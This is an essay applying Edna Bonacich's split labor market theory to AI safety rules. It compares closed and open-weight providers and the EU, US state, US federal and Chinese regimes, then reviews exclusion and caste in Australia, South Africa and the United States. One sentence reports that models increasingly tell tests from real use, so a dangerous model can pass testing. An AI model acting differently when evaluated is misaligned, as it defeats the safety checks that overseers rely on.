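# Safety-compliance costs and the exclusion of cheaper AI providers: a test of split labor market theory

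## Who sells AI services, and who must meet safety requirements?

In 1972, the American sociologist Edna Bonacich published split labor market theory, which attributes hostility between groups of workers to differences in the price of their labor. In her account, the better-paid group tries to shut the cheaper group out of the work or confine it to lesser jobs. Some AI developers may now be in a similar position, because they must meet safety requirements while competing with cheaper sellers who need not. It is hard to judge whether they will behave as Bonacich's better-paid workers did without knowing who the sellers are and which rules apply to each.

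Suppose a ten-person startup wants software to read insurance claims and draft replies. It could pay Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, for each request it sends to a model running on machines Anthropic controls. Or it could download Kimi, a cheaper model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and run it on rented machines, in which case Moonshot may never know about the startup. If the startup's lawyer asks whether either product has passed a safety check, the answer for both depends on whose check she means.

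### Sellers and buyers

Anthropic is a closed developer, meaning it sells access to its models over the internet but keeps their weights (the numbers, fixed in training, that determine how a network turns an input into an output) to itself. OpenAI and Google DeepMind do the same with their main products. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an analysis from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, puts these three clearly ahead at the frontier, the limit of what current models can do. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) describes how the business works. A customer uploads its own data, pays the developer to retrain the model on it (fine-tuning), and then pays a second fee based on how much text goes in and out. Harvey and Thomson Reuters built their assistants for lawyers this way on OpenAI's models. Because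 everything runs on machines the developer controls, the developer can watch for misuse, cut off a customer or withdraw the model.

Open-weight developers give up that control by publishing the weights as a file that anyone can download, run and alter, which can include stripping out the safeguards. People often call such models open source, although the training data and code usually stay private. Moonshot and DeepSeek are the best-known Chinese open-weight developers, and Mistral, in Paris, is the best-known European one. Among American companies, OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025, and Meta and Nvidia have released many. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, December 2026) ranked Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro as the strongest open-weight model and Amazon's Ergo as the strongest American one.

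Hosts are companies that run other developers' models and sell access to them. Amazon and Microsoft added DeepSeek's R1 to their cloud services in early 2025, within weeks of its release. When a startup rents an open-weight model from a host, the host sets the price and decides which filters to apply, and the model's developer may receive none of the revenue and see none of the traffic. A buyer with enough hardware can also host an open-weight model itself.

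Buyers of AI services correspond to employers in Bonacich's theory. Most are firms that build a model into their own product, as Harvey does, or want one for their staff, but government offices also buy. The market exists because few buyers could train a comparable model themselves.

Distillation makes it harder to separate one seller's models from another's. A developer sends a strong model many prompts, then trains a second model to produce similar answers. The developer needs an account with the strong model's seller but not access to the model's weights. Developers routinely distill their own models to get smaller, faster versions, but distilling a competitor's model generally breaks the competitor's terms of service. DeepSeek used R1's outputs to retrain several smaller models, including versions of Meta's Llama, and published them. The Llama versions therefore combine an American company's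 base model with training on a Chinese company's outputs. Tests passed by the original models do not carry over to a distilled model, since its weights are different and it may behave differently.

### Testing and auditing

Pre-release testing checks a finished or nearly finished model before customers get it, usually to find out whether it could help somebody build a weapon or break into computers. The developer can run the tests or let outsiders do it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules from CSIS, another Washington think tank, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI as having agreements to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, test their models before release.

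Such tests have changed how companies release models. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. It also warns that reliable testing has become harder because models more often distinguish a test from real use, which means a dangerous model can pass.

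In an audit, an independent outsider checks whether a developer has met written requirements. The auditor may test the model, read internal records, and assess whether the company followed its own safety plan. CSIS found that California and New York leave outside evaluation optional, while Illinois requires it.

### The rules in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act has the broadest coverage. CSIS concluded that it covers more models and more kinds of harm than any American state law. Anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market must keep technical documentation, give information to firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", which includes risks of large-scale manipulation and violations of rights, the developer must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents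 and secure the weights. The Act presumes systemic risk once training has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. It does not require third-party evaluation.

These duties began in August 2025. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce them by evaluating models, restricting their access to the market and fining providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, August 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*). Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

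In the United States, the binding laws on frontier AI come from the states. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), known as SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework for assessing and reducing "catastrophic risk" and to report critical safety incidents to the state. A risk is catastrophic if a model could foreseeably contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage. According to BillTrack50, a service that tracks legislation, large developers are those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, is similar but requires incident reports within 72 hours; its duties start on January 1, 2027. Illinois followed in mid-2026 with a law that KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) describes as modeled on the other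 two.

These laws might not last, because the Trump administration wants Congress to override state AI laws, and a December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge them in court. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier developers to follow the strictest common standard, which would give three states' rules national effect while they remain in force.

Federal rules are harder to describe because the government has not published them. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, June 2, 2026), directs agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses the benchmark to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted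 partners, whom the developer and the government choose together. The order calls this voluntary and explicitly says it creates no licensing requirement.

Ten days later the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export license before any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, could use its two strongest models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not verify every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone, according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026). They came back on July 1. On June 26 OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and on July 8 Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad release. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published in Lawfare, calls the result a de facto licensing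 system. That description seems fair for these two companies, though it is inferred from two cases and an unpublished document. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) dates the final text of the framework to August. A month later, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that large companies had seen it and open-source developers largely had not.

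China began regulating chatbots before any of these regimes took effect. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, apply to anyone who offers such a service to the public in mainland China. A service that can sway public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register with the authorities, and all output must uphold "core socialist values". The James Madison Institute, an American think tank that opposes government vetting of models, calls this a veto over which AI products citizens can use and what those products may tell them. The description is polemical, but registration does restrict which services can reach the public.

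Chinese developers also test models before release, against a numerical standard. Under technical requirements that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in 2024, a developer must keep a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and another of at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions in the first bank and no more than 5 percent in the second. These tests mostly cover what a model will say, so they overlap only a little with American tests of what a model could help someone do.

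The four sets of rules differ in whom they reach:

| Rules | Foreign providers? | Open-weight models? | Small firms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, if they offer a model in the EU | Yes, with less paperwork unless the model poses systemic risk | Yes; no revenue floor |
| California and New York | Yes, on the wording; nationality plays no part | Yes; no exemption | Mostly no, below $500 million in revenue |
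| US voluntary framework | Apparently not; the focus is on American developers | Reportedly not | Possibly; the executive order sets a capability threshold and no size floor |
| China's Interim Measures | Yes, if they serve the public in mainland China | Only once someone offers the model to the public as a service | Yes; no revenue floor |

The entries for the US framework are the least certain. They come from *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026), which cites three people who spoke anonymously about private conversations. If those people are right, the exemption depends on how a company releases its model, not on where the company is, so Amazon's Ergo would be exempt from review for the same reason as Kimi.

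Reach on paper can also exceed reach in practice. SB 53 counts making a model available for copying or modification as deployment, so publishing weights falls under it, but California would struggle to enforce a penalty against a company with no office or income in the state. And the state laws, like the EU's heavier duties, start from the amount of computation used in training. California's line is 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. A standard estimate multiplies six by the number of parameters active at each step and by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens for V3, its main model of late 2024:

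6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

That is about a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's. Newer Chinese models may well be larger, and the EU can designate a model below its threshold as a systemic risk. Still, an efficient developer based anywhere can build a strong model without having to meet California's safety requirements.

California and New York impose frontier duties only on developers, so an American cloud company takes on none by serving Kimi to American customers. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would also have covered companies that supply computing power, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

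### Compliant in one place, unvetted in another

Whether an AI company counts as vetted depends on which country's rules are applied. DeepSeek and Moonshot answer to a Chinese regulator that can keep a chatbot off the market. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in mainland China, and their models are unvetted by Chinese standards.

Even within one jurisdiction, the labels do not always fit. In July 2025, Meta declined to sign the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary document that developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Neither choice broke the law, because a company can show compliance by other means. Anthropic already had a testing agreement with the US government when the Commerce Department intervened. A small American developer below California's revenue threshold may never have been audited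 and still have met every state requirement that applies to it.

A compliant developer is one that must meet a stated set of requirements, such as those in SB 53 or the AI Act, and does meet them. An unvetted provider is a seller or host that has not passed the audit or test under discussion, though it may have passed others. Neither term means that a model is safe or unsafe.

The startup's lawyer could get a usable answer by checking one requirement at a time. California, for example, requires developers above certain thresholds to publish a catastrophic-risk framework. She can look up whether Claude's developer has published one. If the startup used a copy of Kimi on an American host, she would have to find out whether Kimi's developer, Moonshot, had crossed the thresholds, which the host is not required to know.

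## How does a price gap between workers lead to exclusion or caste?

In split labor market theory, an employer can buy the same work from two groups at different prices. A startup choosing between Claude and a cheaper copy of Kimi is in roughly the same position. In *A Theory of Ethnic Antagonism* (1972), Bonacich set out to explain how that choice turns the two groups of workers against each other. The higher-priced group can defend itself by shutting the cheaper group out, which she called exclusion, or by confining it to lesser jobs, which she called caste.

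The theory draws on movements in which white workers in several countries got their governments to deport people, bar them from skilled jobs and restrict where they could live. Those movements did grave harm, and an AI company that loses customers because of a new rule suffers nothing comparable. The comparison between those workers and AI developers is only about incentives, meaning what a seller gains when a cheaper competitor cannot reach the buyer.

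### What a worker costs

Bonacich defined the price of labor as the worker's total cost to the employer. Her definition, which Whitney (1985) quotes in a thesis on racial conflict in labor markets, includes wages, recruitment, transport, room and board, education, health care if the employer must pay for it, and the cost of labor unrest. In *Split labor market theory*, Brown (2025) also counts training and how likely the workers are to form a union.

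Suppose a mine owner pays each local worker £100 a year and loses another £20 per worker to strikes. Recruits from abroad would accept £50, but the owner would also spend £15 a year on each recruit's passage and £25 on food and housing. The wages differ by £50, but the price of labor differs by only £30 (£120 against £90). If each recruit also needed £30 of training a year, the two groups would cost the same, and the owner would have no reason to switch even though the recruits earned half as much. A labor market is split only if both groups can do the same work and a large difference in price remains after all these costs.

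Bonacich attributed the price gap to differences in workers' resources and motives. A person with no savings cannot hold out for a better offer. Someone who signs a contract before leaving home may not know what the job pays. Immigrants often lack the vote, and their terms of entry may limit their other rights, so they have little protection if an employer cheats them. Motives matter because a worker who plans to go home in two years may put up with conditions that a permanent resident would fight. That worker also has less reason to join a union, since the benefits may come too late.

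Bonacich (1977), in *Race and Class*, traced these differences to national development, imperialism, migration and middlemen. Economic development tends to raise the price of labor, because productivity grows, workers organize and the state starts to provide welfare. Colonial rule lowered the price elsewhere by leaving many people without a livelihood. Migration brought some of those people to employers, often through labor contractors acting as middlemen.

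Ethnicity is deliberately left off the list because Bonacich denied that employers pay a group less because of its race. Conquest and migration produced groups that differed in money, rights and plans, and often in ethnicity as well. In a 1979 paper that Whitney quotes, Bonacich described race, sex and nationality as the "symbolism" in which people express the conflict, and denied that they cause it. If she was right, hostility should fade as the two prices converge, even if the groups' other differences remain. Whitney objected that Bonacich's theory has white workers practicing racial discrimination without actually being racist.

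### The three-way conflict

Bonacich assumed that, other things equal, employers will replace expensive workers with cheaper ones who can do the job, which she called displacement. By the 1970s unions and the law had made direct replacement rare, but she saw several indirect forms of it. An employer can break a skilled job into simple steps that cheaper workers can do, a retailer can import goods that cheaper workers made abroad, and a manufacturer can move its factory to a low-wage country, which Americans called the runaway shop. Bonacich regarded the runaway shop as the same process as immigration, except that the employer moves to the workers.

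Higher-priced workers risk losing their jobs or having their wages cut. They can suffer even if nobody is replaced, because workers bargain less boldly when their employer has a cheaper alternative.

Workers in the cheaper group want the work but have little power over its terms. Employers may bring them in to break a strike without telling them about it, and they may be too poor to leave once they find out. Their weak position keeps their wages low and makes them easy to use against other workers. It also makes them easy to exclude, because they have few votes and few allies to help them resist a hostile law.

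This account differs from the Marxist theories of the time, which mostly held that employers stir up racial hatred to keep workers divided. Brown notes that in Bonacich's theory employers may benefit from the hostility but do not cultivate it. Employers would often prefer less discrimination, since a rule against hiring cheaper workers raises their wage bill. Bonacich therefore counted both exclusion and caste as victories for the higher-priced group over both employers and cheaper workers.

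Bonacich later put more of the blame on employers. *Racism in Advanced Capitalist Society* (Bonacich, 1989) described racism as a system for controlling people to extract the most profit from them. Her earlier and later views are partly compatible, because an employer can profit from workers' weakness without having caused the conflict between them. In 1980 she had already written of two kinds of racial oppression, one from capital and the other from labor.

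### What decides the outcome

According to Bonacich's 1977 paper, the higher-priced group can either block employers' access to cheaper workers or raise the price of those workers until employers gain nothing by hiring them. How the group blocks access depends on where the cheaper workers are and whether anyone can make them leave. Both options require power, usually including some influence over the government.

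| Outcome | When to expect it | What happens to the price difference |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | The higher-priced group is strong, and the state can keep the cheaper group out or remove it | It persists, but employers at home cannot use it |
| Caste arrangement | The higher-priced group is strong, but the cheaper group is already present and cannot be removed | It persists behind rules about who may do which job |
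| Displacement | The higher-priced group is too weak to stop employers | Employers exploit it until the higher-priced workers accept less or lose their jobs |
| Equalization | The higher-priced group can organize the cheaper group or win the same legal standards for everyone | It shrinks as the cheaper group's price rises |

Bonacich developed the theory mainly from cases of exclusion and caste. Equalization received more attention in her later papers on American labor.

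### Exclusion in Australia

Australia was her main case of exclusion. In the nineteenth century, sugar planters in Queensland began to use Pacific Islanders on indentures, contracts that bound a worker to one employer for a fixed term. Recruiters often deceived, coerced or kidnapped them. People who arrived this way could hardly bargain over wages, so their labor was cheap. Chinese immigrants were the other main target of white hostility, and several colonies charged them a special tax to enter.

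The colonies federated in 1901, and two acts of the new national parliament became law that December. The Pacific Island Labourers Act, which became law on December 17, provided for the mass deportation of the Islanders. The Immigration Restriction Act followed six days later. It let officials use a dictation test to turn people away, so they could discriminate by race without the law mentioning race.

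About 10,000 Islanders were living in Australia at the time, most of them working in sugar. The government could remove them because they were few, many were on temporary contracts, and they had almost no political power. A simple version of the theory would predict caste here, since the cheaper group had already arrived, but whether the group can be made to leave seems to matter more.

The planters lost their cheap labor, which supports Bonacich's view that exclusion is a victory over employers too. Whitney cites the white Australia policy as an example of white labor's political power. But other employers got tariffs on imported manufactures in return. Australian governments introduced these around the same time, along with compulsory arbitration of wage disputes, in what historians describe as a compromise between workers and employers. The immigration law kept cheaper workers out, and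 the tariffs raised the price of goods those workers made abroad. Without the tariffs, Australian manufacturers paying white wages might have lost customers to foreign factories that paid less.

The policy lasted until governments dismantled it in stages between 1949 and 1973. Its supporters also wanted a white, British nation for its own sake, so the case fits Bonacich's account but does not prove that the price of labor was the main cause.

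### Caste in the South African gold mines

White miners in South Africa could not have expelled their competitors, because Black Africans were the majority of the population and the mines could not run without them. Johnstone, in *Class conflict and colour bars in the South African gold mining industry*, counted about 20,000 white workers, mostly craftsmen and overseers, and nearly 200,000 African laborers.

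Many of the white miners also had reason to want African laborers in the mines, because they worked as overseers and their jobs depended on having laborers to supervise. Choy (2024), in *A theory of discriminatory institutions*, built this point into an economic model. In the model, workers in the dominant group gain when the oppressed group does tasks that complement their own, but lose when it competes with them for non-labor inputs such as machinery. Depending on which effect is larger, the dominant workers do best by expelling the other group, restricting it to complementary tasks or leaving the market free. Choy applied the model to apartheid. The model adds a condition to Bonacich's theory, because a group powerful enough to exclude another may choose caste instead.

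In an Econlib article on apartheid, the economist Thomas Hazlett recounts how the restrictions developed. He is a partisan of free markets and calls apartheid "socialism with a racist face", but the events he describes closely match the three-way conflict. From the 1890s the Chamber of Mines, which represented the owners, complained about the harassment of African workers, and it later paid for lawsuits against segregation laws. It wanted cheap labor, and the owners often used racist measures themselves when those suited them. White unions wanted segregation laws and formed a political party in 1908 to get them.

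The Mines and Works Act of 1911, known as the first Colour Bar Act, gave the white unions much of what they wanted in the form of a safety rule. A government board certified workers for hazardous jobs, and in practice it treated non-Europeans as unqualified. The courts threw the act out in 1923 after the Chamber of Mines sued, but parliament restored the colour bar in 1926, again in the name of industrial safety. The government admitted that it meant to "counteract the force of economic advantages at present enjoyed by the native". The case is relevant to AI safety rules because it shows that a safety requirement can work as a barrier against cheaper competitors, though it does not show that safety requirements usually have that purpose. In South Africa, the evidence of that purpose came from the government's admission and the board's decisions.

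Between the two acts, the mine owners tried to end the arrangement. In December 1921 they announced that they would dismiss 2,000 highly paid white workers from semiskilled jobs and give the work to Africans. The white union struck and occupied the mining region for two months. The government sent in 7,000 troops with tanks, artillery and aircraft, and about 250 people reportedly died. The owners won at first, but in 1924 voters replaced the government with a coalition that included the white unions' party.

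Hazlett's employment figures follow these changes in power:

| Date | Political situation | Black miners for each white miner |
|---|---|---|
| 1910–18 | First Colour Bar Act in force from 1911 | 8 to 9 |
| 1918 | Unions obtain a "status quo" agreement | 7.4 |
| After 1922 | Owners defeat the strike | 11.4 |
| 1929 | Coalition with the white unions' party has been in office | 8.8 |
| 1953 | Apartheid | 6.4 |

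White workers made up about 12 percent of the workforce under the 1918 agreement and 8 percent after the failed strike. The price of gold and changes in mining methods must also have affected this share, but it moved in the direction the theory predicts each time power changed hands. The state could also favor white workers in its own businesses. Between 1924 and 1933, South African Railways raised the white share of its employees from 10 to 39 percent, while the number of Black employees fell by more than 15,000.

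The harm to Black South Africans went far beyond lost promotions. Pass laws kept them from traveling without government permission, and miners could not bring their families with them. Apartheid, which began after the 1948 election, extended these controls to where people could live and forced whole communities to move.

Job restrictions loosened when white workers had less to fear. During the First World War, high demand for minerals raised employment and pay for all races, and white workers did not object to Black advancement that did not harm them. In the early 1970s, a shortage of skilled white labor led the government to let Africans do skilled work in white areas. Both episodes suggest the conflict depends on the threat of replacement, which a boom can reduce even if the gap in the price of labor between the two groups remains wide.

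### Split and segmented markets

A list of jobs and wages at a South African mine would have shown white overseers on high pay and Black laborers on low pay in different jobs, which would not have looked like a split labor market. Economists in the 1970s had another explanation for that kind of pattern, the dual labor market model. In Wachter's (1974) summary, the model divides the economy into a high-wage primary sector and a low-wage secondary sector. The important difference in the model is between good and bad jobs, and workers confined to the bad ones develop a pattern of unstable employment. *A Theory of Labor Market Segmentation* likewise treats divisions by race, sex and education as signs that groups work in different markets.

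In a segmented market, different groups do different work. In Brown's account, differences in skills and education keep majority and minority workers from competing directly for the same jobs. Bonacich thought they did compete, or would if nobody stopped them. She attributed the difference in the price of their labor more to the bargains each group's history had allowed it to strike with employers than to the sector it worked in.

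One way to tell a split labor market from a segmented one is to ask what employers would do if the rules about who may hold which job disappeared. In a split market they would start replacing higher-paid workers with lower-paid ones, whereas in a segmented market little would change at first, because the low-paid workers lack the training for the better jobs. In 1921 the Chamber of Mines named the number of white workers it wanted to replace, so the market was split even though the colour bar had kept most Black and white miners in different jobs.

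A caste arrangement prevents employers from acting on the price difference but doesn't remove it, so they still have a reason to look for a way around the rules. The white miners had to defend their position repeatedly, with an agreement in 1918, a strike in 1922 and a new law in 1926. Whitney points out that this strategy preserves the threat to the higher-priced group, because keeping the cheaper group weak also keeps it cheap.

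Over time a caste arrangement can also create real segmentation. Black miners with only temporary status had little chance to gain the experience that better jobs required. In 1952 the government spent about 5 percent as much on each Black child's schooling as on each white child's. An employer comparing applicants twenty years later might well have found a difference in skills that the rules had helped to produce.

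### Equalization and the New Deal

Equalization aims to eliminate the price difference. The higher-priced group can recruit cheaper workers into its unions or press the government for minimum standards that cover everyone. Bonacich considered this the only lasting solution but thought it rare, because blocking cheaper workers brings immediate relief, while organizing them is slow and may fail.

The American North turned to equalization after other methods had failed. Sociologist William Julius Wilson's *The Declining Significance of Race* (1978) describes how employers in the early twentieth century used Black workers as strikebreakers and sometimes as permanent replacements for white workers who demanded more pay. White unions could not get a law against this because it would have hurt employers, and a law protecting Black workers' right to compete would have angered the unions, so the government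 mostly stayed out. Racial tension over jobs and housing contributed to deadly riots in East St. Louis in 1917 and Chicago in 1919.

Many unions responded by trying to keep Black workers in unskilled positions, a caste arrangement without the legal backing that South African miners had. Employers kept hiring Black workers anyway, and Wilson considers their determination to do so one of the main reasons that industry-wide unions began to recruit Black members in the 1930s. This suggests that a higher-priced group may also turn to equalization after blocking has failed, because a competitor it cannot keep out is less of a threat as an ally.

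The New Deal, President Franklin Roosevelt's reform program of the 1930s, gave the new approach legal support. In a 1976 paper, Bonacich argued that New Deal labor laws resolved the conflict by protecting unions and outlawing undercutting, which made a coalition of Black and white workers possible. An employer who has to pay every worker in a job at least the same minimum saves much less by replacing one group with another.

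But Wolcott notes that the laws initially excluded farm workers and some service workers from the federal minimum wage, unemployment benefits and union recognition. Citing earlier historians, Wolcott attributes the exclusion to the large share of Black workers in those occupations. These workers gained coverage only after the civil rights movement. The main union law, the Wagner Act of 1935, also lacked the ban on discrimination that civil rights groups had fought for. *Race, Labor, and the Twentieth-Century American State* attributes this to the Democratic Party's need for southern segregationists' votes to pass legislation. The laws therefore set the same terms for many workers but left out a cheaper group.

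Equalization reduced the price difference between Black and white American workers, but it did not cover workers overseas or machines. Bonacich found that as the price of protected labor rose, employers looked for cheaper workers overseas, hired from groups at home that the laws did not protect, or replaced workers with machines. All three responses hurt Black industrial workers more than white ones, and she used them to explain the high Black unemployment that began in the 1930s and became entrenched in the mid-1950s.

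## Has the theory held up in labor history?

Bonacich developed split labor market theory largely from Australia and South Africa, so its fit with those two countries is weak evidence for it. Other researchers have since tested it on American cases. It explains fairly well why higher-priced workers turn against cheaper ones, but is less good at explaining which side wins. The winners also do not always end up better off.

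### Who won Chinese exclusion?

In the 1870s Chinese workers made between half and three-quarters of California's boots and shoes, and there were four applicants for each job. In 1882 Congress passed the Chinese Exclusion Act, which banned Chinese laborers from entering the United States and stopped Chinese residents from becoming citizens. *The Impact of the Chinese Exclusion Act on the Economic Development* (Long, Medici and colleagues, 2024) describes competition with white workers as a central motive for the law, alongside open racial hostility.

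Terry Boswell, a sociologist, applied Bonacich's theory to this case in a 1986 article on discrimination against Chinese immigrants between 1850 and 1882. In Brown's summary, Boswell attributed the exclusion movement to white workers who felt threatened by Chinese immigration and organized politically against it. The vote in Congress fits that account. Every representative and senator from the western states, where almost all Chinese immigrants lived, supported the law. The main opponents were business owners, who doubted they could replace their Chinese workers.

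It is less clear that white workers had the power the theory requires. About 85 percent of Americans lived east of Illinois in 1880, far from the workers who most wanted exclusion. California's Workingmen's Party, whose leader Denis Kearney campaigned against the Chinese, had no direct influence in national politics. Batzell (2020), in *Free Labour Capitalism Anti Slavery Origins of Chinese Exclusion*, says the party held power locally, was frustrated at the state level and split over the 1880 presidential election. But Batzell also thinks the party's brief success in California ensured that both national parties would back exclusion in 1882.

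The historian Andrew Gyory put more of the responsibility on national politicians seeking votes. The sociologist Stanford Lyman disputed this in New Politics, quoting a 1942 convention of the California State Federation of Labor that credited Kearney and other pioneers of the San Francisco unions. A union federation's praise for its founders sixty years later isn't strong evidence of why Congress acted. The two accounts are also compatible, since politicians win votes by offering something voters want. But if Gyory is even partly right, a higher-priced group may not need much power of its own, as long as two stronger parties both want its support.

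Hilton's 1975 master's thesis, *A Social History of Chinese Immigration and the Resulting Ethnic Antagonism*, examined whether exclusion was a defeat for employers. Hilton went through the trades one at a time, from gold mining and railroad building to cigar factories and laundries. The evidence was mixed, but Hilton concluded that the law did not seriously hurt the owners of capital and that they kept their advantage over labor.

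Hilton's question reveals circular reasoning in how people use the theory. Bonacich predicted exclusion where the higher-priced group is strong. If passing an exclusion law counts as proof of that strength, the prediction cannot fail. Testing it requires independent evidence of strength, and Hilton notes that American labor was generally weak against employers in the late 1800s.

### The steel strike of 1919

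The steel strike is a useful second case because workers in the cheaper group had a choice. In 1918 and 1919 the American Federation of Labor tried to organize the steel industry. Thousands of Black workers had recently moved to northern cities, where employers could hire them for less and many unions discriminated against them. Booker T. Washington had warned in 1913 that union prejudice would create "a race of strike breakers".

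Employers used an estimated 30,000 to 40,000 Black strikebreakers to defeat the strike. That figure, which *African-American Strikebreaking from the Civil War to the New Deal* repeats, comes from William Z. Foster, who led the strike. He had a defeat to explain, so the figure may be high. The Interchurch Report, a church-sponsored inquiry of the time, also named the successful use of strikebreakers as a main cause of the strike's failure.

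*Racial Conflict and Split Labor Markets*, Brown's article on the organizing campaign, attributed the racial conflict to the split labor market. But an industry-wide gap in the price of labor can't explain why Black workers might break a strike in one place and join it in another. Brown and Boswell (1995) took up that problem in *Strikebreaking or Solidarity in the Great Steel Strike of 1919*, using two methods that sociologists seldom combined.

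The first was game theory, which studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. A Black worker who joined a strike could lose his job supporting a union that would later shut him out. A white union that admitted Black members gained little if they went back to work during a strike. Both groups could do better by cooperating, but each had reason to distrust the other.

The second method was qualitative comparative analysis, or QCA. The researcher records whether each of several conditions is present in each case, then looks for combinations of conditions that occur with a given outcome. QCA can detect a condition that matters only in combination with others. For instance, a supply of cheaper workers might lead to strikebreaking where the union is weak but not where it is strong. The method suits a small number of cases, but classifying one or two of them differently can change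 the result.

Brown and Boswell therefore separate the temptation to undercut from the decision to do it. The price gap creates the temptation, but other conditions have to explain how workers respond, and organization is an obvious candidate. Boswell, Brown and two co-authors later covered the period from the Civil War to the civil rights movement in *Racial Competition and Class Solidarity*. Racial competition usually defeated union organizing, but the industrial unions of the 1930s and 1940s united Black and white workers on several occasions, during a depression and despite overt racism. Evidently, a price gap and a shortage of jobs do not make conflict inevitable.

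### Employers, the state and the market

The economist Michael Reich reached the opposite conclusion from Bonacich about who gains and who loses from racial division. In a 1971 article, he compared 48 large American metropolitan areas using 1960 census data and found that incomes were more unequal among whites where Black families earned less relative to white families. Reich argued that racial division weakens unions, so employers gain and most white workers lose.

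A correlation across cities cannot prove that, but the steel strike illustrates Reich's argument well. White unions discriminated, Black workers had little reason to support them, and the steel companies won. Bonacich could reply that employers can profit from a conflict they didn't cause. White workers may exclude a cheaper group because they fear for their jobs this year, and end up with a weaker union later as a result.

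The sociologist Michael Burawoy focused more on the state. In a 1976 article he compared Black migrant miners in South Africa with Mexican farm workers in California. An employer can pay a migrant very little if the migrant's family stays behind, because the home community bears the cost of raising children and caring for the old. For this to last, the government must let the worker in, keep the family out and send the worker home. In Burawoy's account, the state helps create the cheap labor that other workers object to.

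Burawoy's difference from Bonacich is partly one of emphasis, since Bonacich had already listed legal status among the reasons some workers cost less, but it affects what the theory predicts. Bonacich mostly treated the government as something the higher-priced group tries to capture, whereas Burawoy argued that the government itself helps set the price of labor. The South African history in Choy's paper supports Burawoy. It describes officials taxing Black people to push them into wage work and banning them from renting white-owned land so that farmers could get labor.

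Competitive-market economists doubted that such a price gap could last. In *Economic Theory and Racial Wage Differentials*, Reynolds (1973) imagined an industry in which white workers cost $3 an hour and equally productive Black workers cost $2. A firm that hires Black workers saves a dollar an hour on each and can expand at its competitors' expense. As more firms do this, demand for Black workers rises and demand for white workers falls until the two wages are equal. Only some employers need to seek profit for this to happen. Even if white workers refused to work alongside Black workers, Reynolds expected separate workforces with equal pay.

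Bonacich partly agreed, since she also expected employers to prefer the cheaper group. Reynolds was describing an open market, and exclusion and caste are ways of closing it. His argument is still a problem for her theory, because it implies that a price gap needs something to sustain it. A steady supply of new migrants or laws that keep the cheaper group from bargaining could do this. Without either, the gap might close before anyone organized a movement against it.

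*Competition, Racism, and Hiring Practices among California Manufacturers, 1860–1882*, a study of four industries by the economists Martin Brown and Peter Philips (1986), offers some evidence on how competition affects hiring. White women, the usual source of cheap factory labor, were scarce after the Gold Rush, so employers hired Chinese men despite widespread anti-Chinese racism. When white women became easier to find, canneries and woolen mills began hiring them instead, but the more competitive shoe and cigar industries kept their Chinese workers.

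That seems to support Reynolds, but Philips, describing the study in the University of Utah's *Papers Analyzing Issues of Race, Gender and Immigration*, wrote that competitive pressure also stimulated racial discrimination. The market therefore brought back some of the prejudice it had reduced.

One of the exceptions Reynolds allowed complicates Bonacich's idea of equalization. If a union contract or a law sets pay above the market rate, more people apply than the employer needs, and the employer can then choose by race at no cost. South African governments made use of this. Choy recounts that the Minimum Wages Act of 1925 set high minimums in traditionally white occupations, which effectively kept Black workers out, even though everyone in those jobs was formally on the same terms. Where employers hire a group mainly because it is cheap, a rule that removes the price difference can exclude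 that group.

### When does a dominant group prefer exclusion?

Bonacich's theory explains the choice between exclusion and caste mainly by whether the cheaper group can be kept out. Choy's 2024 model instead assumes that the dominant group controls the government and chooses whichever arrangement gives its own workers the highest wage.

Production in the model consists of many tasks, and workers from either group can do any of them. The dominant group can reserve a share of the tasks, R, for itself. Output also depends on Z, which stands for everything other than labor, such as land or machinery. If some tasks are reserved, a dominant-group worker earns

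w = (∂F/∂L) × (L × R / α)^(1/σ)

Here L is the effective amount of labor in the economy, α is the number of dominant-group workers, and σ measures how easily work in the reserved tasks can replace work in the open ones.

The first part of the formula, ∂F/∂L, is the extra output from one more unit of labor. It reflects the competition for land and machinery, and rises when the other group does less. The second part is the gain from complementary work. As the dominant group reserves more tasks for itself, this complementarity effect eventually hurts that group.

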